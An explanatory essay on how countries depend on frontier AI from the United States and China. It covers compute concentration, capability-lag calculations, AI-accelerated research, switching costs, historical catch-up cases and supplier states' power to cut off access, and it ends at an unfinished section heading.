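# Preventing a permanent divide between AI-sovereign and AI-dependent countries

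## What AI dependence is and how unequal it is now

A country is AI-dependent when it gets its advanced AI from abroad on terms it cannot set alone. Nearly every country is dependent to some degree. A few companies in the United States and China build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and most of the world's governments, firms and households use them over the internet as customers. A foreign government can interrupt this access. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world.

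*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes that episode and uses "producer states" as shorthand for the United States and China, with all other countries "dependent states" to varying degrees. "Supplier state" is a slightly wider term that covers any state with legal power over frontier developers or over something they cannot do without, such as chips. AI sovereignty, the opposite of dependence, is a state's ability to decide how people and institutions on its territory use AI, and to keep using it if a foreign supplier withdraws. Countries fall along a dependency gradient, from those most able to obtain, run and control AI without another state's permission to those least able.

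### The AI stack

People in the field describe what an AI service needs as a stack, usually with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds data and skilled people, among other things.

Energy is the bottom layer, and the one a state is most likely to supply for itself if it has a reliable grid. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts access to electricity at 98.1% in the Global North and 88.9% in the Global South, but having electricity at home is a far lower bar than the steady, round-the-clock supply that data centres need.

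The chips are specialised processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. American firms design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). China has its own, from Huawei, but in small quantities. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from the research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power (compute) in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. A layer is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that one of them can deny it to others, and chips are the clearest case.

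Cloud companies rent out the chips housed in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford figures reported by MeriTalk. But the number of data centres is a worse guide to a country's compute, because they vary enormously in size. A Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

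A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of finding them. Chips process large amounts of text, images or code and keep adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the material well. For a government programme, South Korea's SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model, which is well short of the frontier, on 1,024 Nvidia chips, later 1,536, over about 73 days. These training figures come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

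Inference is running a trained model to do work. Each answer takes little compute, but requests arrive constantly, and a hospital or tax office that relied on a model would notice the loss of inference by the next morning. Woodward and Rogoyski consider control over inference achievable even for states that start with very little, but they think nearly all states are unable to train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

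Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot turn them off. But running one can require a lot of compute. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of twenty of the chips SK Telecom used, and answering requests takes additional memory.

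Data means both the material a model learns from and the records its users give it. Singh and Sengupta stress that storing data in a country is different from controlling it. For example, a law can require a company to store health records on domestic servers while a foreign operator still manages them. Applications are the products people use, such as a chat assistant or a translation tool in a tax office. Local firms can write applications, but many of these send each request to a foreign company's model and fail when that model becomes unavailable. Without skilled people, a country cannot run, adapt or repair any of this.

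### Sovereignty by degree and by layer

No country supplies the whole AI stack on its own. CNAS notes that even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. Sovereignty therefore comes in degrees, and a country can have much of it at one layer and none at another, which CSET calls "partial sovereignty".

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, try to write this down exactly. They give sovereignty four pillars: data ($D$), compute ($C$), models ($M$) and norms ($N$), the last meaning how well AI systems fit a country's languages, values and cultural priorities. Each pillar runs from 0 to 1, and the overall index is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

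$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Money buys capacity with diminishing returns. For data, spending $x_D$ yields $D = 1 - e^{-a_D x_D}$, where $a_D$ is larger in a country with better institutions and suppliers. When $a_D x_D$ equals 1 the country has 63% of full control, and doubling the budget takes it only to 86%. Compute and norms follow the same rule. Models get a bonus for having data and compute together, whose size $\theta$ sets:

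$$M = \min\{1,\ 1 - e^{-a_M x_M} + \theta D C\}$$

If either data or compute is zero, the bonus disappears. Singh and Sengupta conclude that model control is then hard to achieve in practice, but in their formula, enough direct spending on models still pushes $M$ close to 1 in a country with no compute. Adding up the pillars causes a similar problem. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.8 on data, models and norms but zero on compute gets 0.6 overall, the same as a country that scores 0.6 on all four. The first country could run none of its models if its foreign cloud provider left, so the pillars are more useful when considered separately.

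Foreign technology also brings benefits, and the model has room for them. A government chooses its openness $O$, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full networking, and should stop where

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{gk}{1+kO} = \lambda p$$

The left side is the gain from a little more openness, where $\alpha$ is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, and $g$ and $k$ set the size of the gains. The right side is $p$, the harm from a little more exposure, times $\lambda$, the government's sensitivity to risk. Complete isolation is best only if the first foreign link does more harm than good. The assumption that $p$ is constant is doubtful, because real exposure tends to do no harm for years and then a great deal in a week.

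### Being behind, and not using AI at all

Capability lag is the time between the leaders reaching a level of AI capability and another country being able to reach it. A country can lag without depending on anyone's permission. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and although the model performs below the frontier, the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A government that subscribes to the newest American model has almost no lag in what it can use, but it is wholly dependent.

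China supplies AI models but is itself short of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute.

Low use of AI is different from dependence on it. Microsoft estimates that only 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in early 2026, which put the United States 21st in the world, but this does not make the country dependent. In poor countries, low use more often reflects a lack of the basics needed to use AI. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) counts nearly four billion people without them, and the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the constraints. A ministry that has never bought an AI service loses nothing when a supplier withdraws.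 It becomes dependent when it buys a service and comes to rely on it, so a programme that helps countries catch up in AI use can also widen the gap in control.

### How concentrated supply is

CNAS estimates that the United States and China together account for 90% of the compute for building and running frontier AI. The figure comes from data on large AI computing clusters that Epoch AI published in June 2025, which covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total as of March that year. CSET gives what is probably the same estimate, as 75% for the United States and 15% for China, and Woodward and Rogoyski take their figure from CNAS. All three sources therefore very likely rely on one measurement from a partial sample.

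In October 2026, Epoch AI used a different method, working out from customs records where AI compute has ended up since 2022, including chips China makes for itself. It put 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for the rest of the world, compared with 10% in the earlier estimate. The two methods are too different for this to show progress. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also explains that a company with headquarters in one country may build data centres in another, so some of that 18% presumably belongs to American firms. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

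Models are even more concentrated. CNAS finds that companies in the United States and China developed virtually all of the top-ranked models on the LMArena leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. LMArena asks people which of two anonymous answers to the same question they prefer, so a model's rank reflects how much people like its answers, which is not quite the same as what it can do. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the two countries also account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026.

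The gap between the two suppliers was narrow in the spring. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* cites Stanford's scores of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. With that difference, voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. A dependent state that falls out with one supplier state may be able to turn to the other, but it would then depend on that one instead.

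### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% a quarter earlier. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. Microsoft estimates use in each country from anonymised activity on its own platforms, correcting for internet access, population and the market shares of devices and operating systems. The figures come from two news reports, RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026, in Thai) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026, in Chinese).

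Microsoft describes the divide as widening. The gap between AI use in the North and in the South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but the ratio hardly changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.78. Use in the South is growing at almost the same rate from a lower base, so if both kept their pace, the gap in percentage points would keep widening until the North began to run out of new users.

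The figures for Africa need more care than the rest. When Microsoft lacks data for a country, it uses the regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, therefore has the same 10.1% in the first-quarter table as eleven other West African countries.

Kenya's 8.7% does seem to be its own estimate, since its earlier values match no neighbour's. But *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month. The survey leaves out everyone who is offline, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because both numbers could be right only if about 9% of working-age Kenyans were online. People who answer online surveys are probably keener on AI tools than most,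 and Microsoft may have too little data on what Kenyans do on their phones, so the true share is very uncertain.

### Three countries on the gradient

The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use in the world. Microsoft put the rate in the first quarter at 70.1% in the Emirates, 42.2% in the United Kingdom and 8.7% in Kenya. The Emirati rate had risen to 73.3% by the second quarter.

The Emirates also lead in data centres, at least by investment. CNAS lists a $3.54 billion cloud for Abu Dhabi's government with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Together, the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment disclosed by governments. Britain has a working national compute programme. The CNAS index records none in Sub-Saharan Africa, including Kenya, before 2026, when Ghana and South Africa launched theirs.

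The three depend equally on others for chips, because none of them makes the processors. CNAS finds it hard to envision a national compute project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology. Abu Dhabi's cloud, for example, keeps sensitive data in the emirate, but Nvidia supplies the chips and Oracle operates the service.

Britain is ahead of the Emirates and Kenya on models and data. CNAS finds operational programmes in all three of compute, models and data in only a handful of places, including Britain, India, South Korea and Taiwan. It does not name the Emirates among them. Emirati model-building draws on Qwen, an open-weight family from China's Alibaba, so the country relies on one supplier state for chips and partly on the other, China, for models. Kenya has less to build with. CSET counts it, like the Emirates, among the countries that can host systems from Zhipu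 AI, a Chinese firm that sells its models together with the hardware to run them. Systems hosted this way in Nairobi would still depend on Chinese technology.

Britain again ranks first for skilled people. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute, working with an American counterpart, published a test of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after the model came out. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is also based in London, though an American company owns it. Kenya is training people in all 47 of its counties. *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a programme that the government runs with a supplier.

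The countries that use AI most would lose most in the week after a withdrawal of access. Abu Dhabi, which wants to be the world's first fully AI-native government by 2027, would probably suffer badly. Britain would suffer less, and Kenya least, unless the survey's estimate of Kenya's AI use is more accurate than Microsoft's.

### When a divide is permanent

A divide is permanent when a dependent state cannot end its dependence at a cost it could bear, even with good policy and decades to act. Dependence that results from a bad contract or neglected universities is not permanent, because better policy could fix it. A lag of two or three years does not qualify either. South Korea was poor and deeply dependent on foreign technology in 1960, but it now makes some of the most advanced chips in the world, so its dependence was not permanent.

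The cost condition matters because almost any state could end its dependence if it gave up enough. A country that could run its own AI only by closing its hospitals has no realistic way to do so. But ending dependence does not require a frontier model. A state is no longer dependent when no single supplier can stop the AI that its essential services run on, even if that AI is a year or two old.

The figures above can't settle whether today's divide meets the test, because they describe countries' positions at one moment, and the test depends on whether the cost of leaving a dependent position rises faster than a country's means to pay it. Positions are certainly changing, as CNAS counted one government-backed sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026, though 40% of the countries in the index had only one.

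## How a gap in AI capability could become permanent

Five processes could make it harder every year for a country to stop depending on foreign AI. The frontier costs more to reach. Revenue, data and researchers flow to the companies already there, and AI speeds up those companies' research. Users in other countries lose the skills they would need to switch, and their governments lose tax revenue as income moves abroad. Each process can also reverse. Several groups track costs closely, but hardly anyone has measured lost skills.

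### The rising cost of the frontier

The cost of training frontier models is now growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An earlier Epoch AI study found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, roughly the size of today's largest, costs $38 billion up front. Abu Dhabi's government cloud costs less than a tenth of that.

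Costs can't rise at this pace for long. Each year, the compute in a frontier training run grows fivefold, but the compute in all the AI chips sold per quarter grows only 2.5-fold, so the biggest run's share of the world's new chips doubles. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute so far, but Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest run worth doing, about nine months, around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips even faster to keep up the pace.

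Funding for frontier AI could run out sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than most other industries would tolerate. If investors pulled back, the leaders' budgets would stop growing and chips would probably get cheaper, which would help any follower that could still pay for electricity and staff.

### How far behind a follower ends up

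A short calculation shows how rising budgets and falling costs work together. Suppose the leader's training budget is $B$ in year 0 and grows by a factor $g$ every year. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor $d$ every year, so a dollar in year $t$ buys $d^t$ times as much as in year 0. The leader's effective training in year $t$ is therefore $B(gd)^t$. A follower that spends a share $s$ of the leader's budget gets $sB(gd)^t$. Its lag $\tau$ is the number of years since the leader was at that level:

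$$sB(gd)^t = B(gd)^{t-\tau}$$

Dividing both sides by $B(gd)^t$ leaves $s = (gd)^{-\tau}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln s}{\ln(gd)}$$

If budgets grow 3.5-fold and costs fall 2.8-fold each year, and the follower spends 1% of what the leader spends, the lag is 4.61 divided by 2.28, or about two years. The lag doesn't depend on the year $t$, so it stays at about two years for as long as the follower keeps spending 1% as much as the leader.

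Now freeze the follower's budget at $sB$. It still gains from falling costs but no longer from rising spending, and the same steps give

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln s}{\ln(gd)} + t\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln(gd)}$$

The second term adds about 0.55 years to the follower's lag every year. The follower's models keep improving because each dollar buys 2.8 times as much as it did the year before, but the leader's models improve faster.

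Current estimates put $d$ higher than 2.8. It has two parts, better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. For algorithms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a yearly saving in compute of two to six times, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to sixty times. Researchers measure this by finding the first model to reach some level of capability and then looking for later models that reach it with less compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. Few models are close enough to compare, which helps to explain the wide range. With $g$ at 3.5, the results are:

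| Yearly saving from better algorithms | Total yearly fall in cost ($d$) | Lag at 1% of the leader's budget | Lag added each year on a frozen budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.0× | 2.0 years | 0.53 years |
| 3× | 4.5× | 1.7 years | 0.46 years |
| 6× | 8.9× | 1.3 years | 0.36 years |
| 60× | 89× | 0.8 years | 0.22 years |

The steady lag is short in every row, and because it depends on the logarithm of $s$, even a follower with 0.1% of the leader's budget would be only two and a half years behind in the second row. But keeping the same share becomes more expensive as the leader's budget grows. If the leader spends $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's current rate for all its compute, 1% is $400 million, which many governments could afford. After four more years of 3.5-fold annual growth, 1% is $60 billion. Hardly any government would pay that, so most followers will look more like the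 frozen case. The leader would then be spending $6 trillion a year, which no company could afford, so $g$ has to fall at some point. If it falls to 1, a follower on a frozen budget stops falling further behind.

The lag model's main assumption is that knowledge reaches the follower, since both sides share the same $d$. Some knowledge spreads through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Developers also copy one another through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the second row, if all of this stopped and the follower gained only from better chips, it would fall another 0.4 years behind every year, even if it kept paying its 1%.

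Followers with little compute may also gain less from the knowledge they do get. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could be due to two changes that help more at larger scale: a new model design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and data. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. A frozen budget would then both limit a follower's compute and keep it too small to benefit from the leaders' best ideas.

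The calculation also assumes that everyone can buy chips at the same price, which export controls already prevent. It leaves out staff costs, which made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing the models in Epoch AI's earlier study. And it measures the gap in years, although capabilities now improve more each year. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6 a year. At these rates, a two-year lag that used to equal 12 points now equals 28.

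A comparison with real models suggests that the calculation underestimates how much followers gain from copying. The best open-weight model for hacking tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the rates in the second row, Z.ai would need more than a fifth of the leader's training budget to be that close. All Chinese companies together own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, so Z.ai very likely got that close by learning from others.

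### Cheaper to use, but not to train

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a much faster fall in cost. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

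The figure of 13 is for the price of running a finished model, while $d$ is for the cost of making one. Using 13 as $d$ in the lag formula would wrongly cut the lag at 1% to 1.2 years. The running price can fall while the training cost stays the same, for example when a developer serves the model on better chips or accepts a smaller profit. Developers can even spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Luna was probably inexpensive to use partly because OpenAI had already paid for much larger models that could help train it. A follower would have to pay for that work as well or copy the result.

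The figure is also an uncertain guide to future prices. The price of any given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. Earlier estimates also varied widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall came from investors covering the companies' losses. Subsidised prices could rise again once customers depend on the service.

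Cheap AI benefits a dependent country, but it also makes dependence more attractive. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier developers' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance, so open models threaten those developers less than it appears. A ministry that might have run an older model on its own machines can often get the same quality from a foreign supplier for almost nothing.

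### Revenue, data and researchers

Companies at the frontier can use their revenue to pay for the next model. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* explains why this could ruin companies behind the frontier. If copying the frontier costs a fixed percentage of what the frontier costs, and most of the revenue goes to whoever has the best model, a follower's costs grow as fast as the leader's but its revenue doesn't. The follower then loses more money every year until a government has to rescue it.

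So far, the revenue is going to the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at about $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public firms. These figures leave out the companies' enormous compute bills, so they are a poor guide to profit. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that the United States and China also have a large share of the best researchers. The advantage from user data is harder to judge. A company with a billion users sees more of its models' mistakes than a company with a million, but outsiders can't tell how much this improves the next model.

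If customers find a cheap model good enough, the leading developers would lose revenue to competitors. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that a developer would struggle to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability. A Google memo that leaked in 2023 had already warned that frontier developers had "no moat" to protect them from competitors. Three years later their revenues are far larger, so customers evidently still pay extra for the newest models, at least for some work. Countries that are behind could also win researchers back, since a scientist who has trained models in California can move home if their home country has enough compute.

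### AI that speeds up AI research

If the leading companies' AI can do AI research, their lead could help them progress faster. The three main American developers gave different accounts of this in 2026.

Anthropic went furthest, saying in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two parts. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

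Cotra's view rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an outside evaluation group where Cotra works, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. The results appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers' models combined is 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

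OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It expected that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many bottlenecks. The company's November figures show similar unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and did well at checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

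Google DeepMind disagreed with both at first. In October it said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. The companies' accounts may differ mainly because they measure different things. AI can write most of a company's code while people's decisions and the supply of chips still determine how fast the company progresses. Anthropic's case has had the most outside scrutiny, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

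Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The effect on a follower's lag depends on whether the extra knowledge spreads. In the second row of the table, a follower with 1% of the leader's budget is 1.7 years behind. If all the effective training behind the leader's models now grows 1.7 times as fast, that lag shrinks to one year when every new technique leaks out, but grows by 0.4 years every year when none of the extra progress does.

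Anthropic's redactions, which the company described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," suggest that less knowledge will leak. Theft could still spread it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, but that would narrow the gap between the two supplier states and do little for Kenya or Britain.

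*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks of research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* similarly warns that middle powers "will never be able to catch up" if models keep needing colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if advanced AI can improve itself rapidly. Both arguments are too strong if research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, because the leader would reach the hard problems first and slow down. Followers can also rent the leader's AI for their own research, as long as the supplier allows it.

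A country with excellent scientists but few chips can sometimes make up for its lack of compute with ingenuity. Automated research would weaken that advantage, because the countries with the most compute could run the most AI researchers. Heavy use of AI agents is already expensive, with OpenAI's heaviest users running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million over a working year.

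### What users lose

Switching costs can gradually make a country's dependence on foreign AI hard to reverse. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments could lock themselves into systems that are extremely expensive and politically difficult to change. An agency that adopts a foreign AI service rewrites its software and procedures to suit it, and would have to do that work again to switch. The paper adds that foreign companies now sell "sovereignty as a service", such as local clouds, which can look like control while deepening the dependence. Portable data and interchangeable models would make switching easier.

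The economist Tera Allas (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI and sovereignty* that countries nearly always have alternatives when a supplier cuts them off. Allas cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist in three-quarters of concentrated trade. Substitutes can also help. If Madagascar stopped exporting vanilla, people would use the synthetic kind. If there is no substitute, a country can go back to an older technology, as navies can by navigating by the stars if satellite positioning fails, or rebuild the industry from scratch at great expense.

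But navies can do this only because they keep training people to do it. Doctors may already be losing a skill because of AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. When experienced doctors worked without the system, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop, and it covers a single skill over a few months. If the effect is real, regular practice without AI would probably reverse it, as long as some people who learned the old way are still working.

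Whether income moves abroad depends mostly on the price of AI. Suppose a firm pays ten clerks a combined $100,000 a year, which the state taxes at 20%, and then replaces them with a foreign AI service that costs $30,000. If the state taxes profits at 25%, it loses $20,000 in tax on wages but collects $17,500 on the firm's extra profit. If the service costs $90,000 instead, the state collects only $2,500 on the extra profit, and nearly all the money that used to pay the clerks leaves the country. The clerks lose their jobs in both cases. Competition between suppliers would hold the price down and keep most of the gain at home, and the fall in prices so far is the best evidence that this can happen. A supplier with no serious rival could charge the higher price, and a country that had also lost its clerks' skills would have to pay it.

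### Carnegie's four scenarios

A two-year lag matters little if two-year-old AI is good enough for a country's needs. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026, therefore sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the frontier premium, which is how much better the best systems are than open or other cheap ones.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
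|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

A permanent divide is most likely in the scenario called Chokepoint World. In it, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, because the gains come from large amounts of compute and the leaders have learned to prevent distillation and guard their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the Chinese developers fall behind. The US government then has a reason to restrict the best models and the ability to do so. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise other countries to find a position in the supply chain that the leaders need, a strategy the researchers consider useful in almost every scenario.

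If progress is fast and the premium is small, a country can get good AI from many places, and the main danger is being slow to reorganise its firms and government around it. The country can easily stop depending on one supplier, because another supplier or an open model is always close behind. In Tiered Access, a supplier can still ration the best models, but the frontier moves slowly enough for a patient follower to catch up. Adopt for Advantage is the mildest case, in which AI resembles earlier business software and countries benefit by using it well.

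The two variables are connected because growth that relies on huge amounts of compute can produce both fast progress and a large premium. Progress is clearly fast, but the size of the premium is hard to judge. An open model is half a year behind in hacking, which suggests Transform or Die, while the American restrictions of June 2026 look more like Chokepoint World. The premium can also be small for translating letters and very large for defending a power grid, so one country may be in both worlds at once.

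### What happened to earlier followers

Economists have debated permanent dependence since 1950, when Raúl Prebisch, in *The Economic Development of Latin America and Its Principal Problems*, and Hans Singer, in *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries*, argued that poor countries had to export more and more raw materials to buy the same manufactured goods. In their account, when factories in rich countries became more productive, strong unions and large firms turned the gains into higher wages and profits. When mines and farms in poor countries became more productive, competition and surplus labour pushed prices down, so the gains went to foreign buyers.

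There is moderate evidence that commodity prices fall relative to the prices of manufactured goods over time. Grilli and Yang (1988), in *Primary Commodity Prices, Manufactured Goods Prices, and the Terms of Trade of Developing Countries*, found that they fell by about 0.5% a year from 1900 to 1986, or about a third in total. AI differs from the manufactured goods in this pattern because its price is falling very quickly, which benefits the countries that import it. But Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worry more about what poor countries sell. AI that saves labour and raw materials lowers the value of both, and most poor countries have little else to export. If wages in call centres and clothing factories fall along with the price of AI, cheap AI won't make those countries richer. Korinek and Stiglitz also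 expect the profits to go to a few dominant firms in rich countries.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto were less fatalistic in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969). They argued that dependent countries could industrialise and grow while foreign companies and their local partners kept control of the technology. In their view, the outcome depended on politics inside each country, including who gained from the foreign connection. The AI equivalent would be a country that uses AI widely and grows well but cannot change supplier, because its most influential firms benefit from the current one. The United Arab Emirates could become such a country.

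South Korea and Taiwan are the strongest evidence that such a gap need not be permanent. A Taiwanese government laboratory licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. Its work led to TSMC, which now makes most of the world's advanced chips. Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from the American company Micron in 1983, and about ten years later it was the world's largest memory-chip maker. But such cases are rare. *China 2030* (2013), from the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, counted 101 middle-income economies in 1960, of which only 13 had become rich by 2008.

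Countries trying to catch up in chipmaking also had more time than those trying to catch up in AI. By an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises about 19% a year. At that rate, a country that waited three years had to spend 1.7 times as much to reach the same position. At the current growth in AI training costs, it would have to spend 43 times as much.

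China's record shows that catching up depends heavily on what foreign suppliers are willing to sell. China caught up in one industry after another while foreign companies sold it machinery and shared designs in joint ventures, and it then took the lead in electric cars. In advanced chips, where the United States and its allies refuse to sell it the best equipment, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia despite years of heavy spending. Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are, and their developers could read the leading labs' papers and train on the answers of those labs' models.

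## How supplier states can withdraw or restrict access

Governments can limit what their companies sell abroad. American officials can stop the supply of AI at four points: the chips, the computing power that data centres rent out, a model's weights, and the running service that customers reach over the internet. They first cut off a running service in June 2026, when the public worldwide lost access to Anthropic's best model for nearly three weeks.

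### Power at the hub of a network

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a few states come to have this kind of power. Global networks tend to grow around a small number of hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's main examples are internet infrastructure and SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

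Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. The theory fits well but not perfectly, because a ministry that loses one AI model can buy another, whereas losing SWIFT cuts a bank off from thousands of other banks. The AI chokepoint is therefore only as strong as the frontier premium. The panopticon effect fits better, because a company that runs a model can see what its customers ask. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days as a condition of using Fable 5, one of the two models in the June case, so that it could investigate misuse. A company subject to American law therefore held a month of requests from any foreign government that used the model.

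### Four points of control

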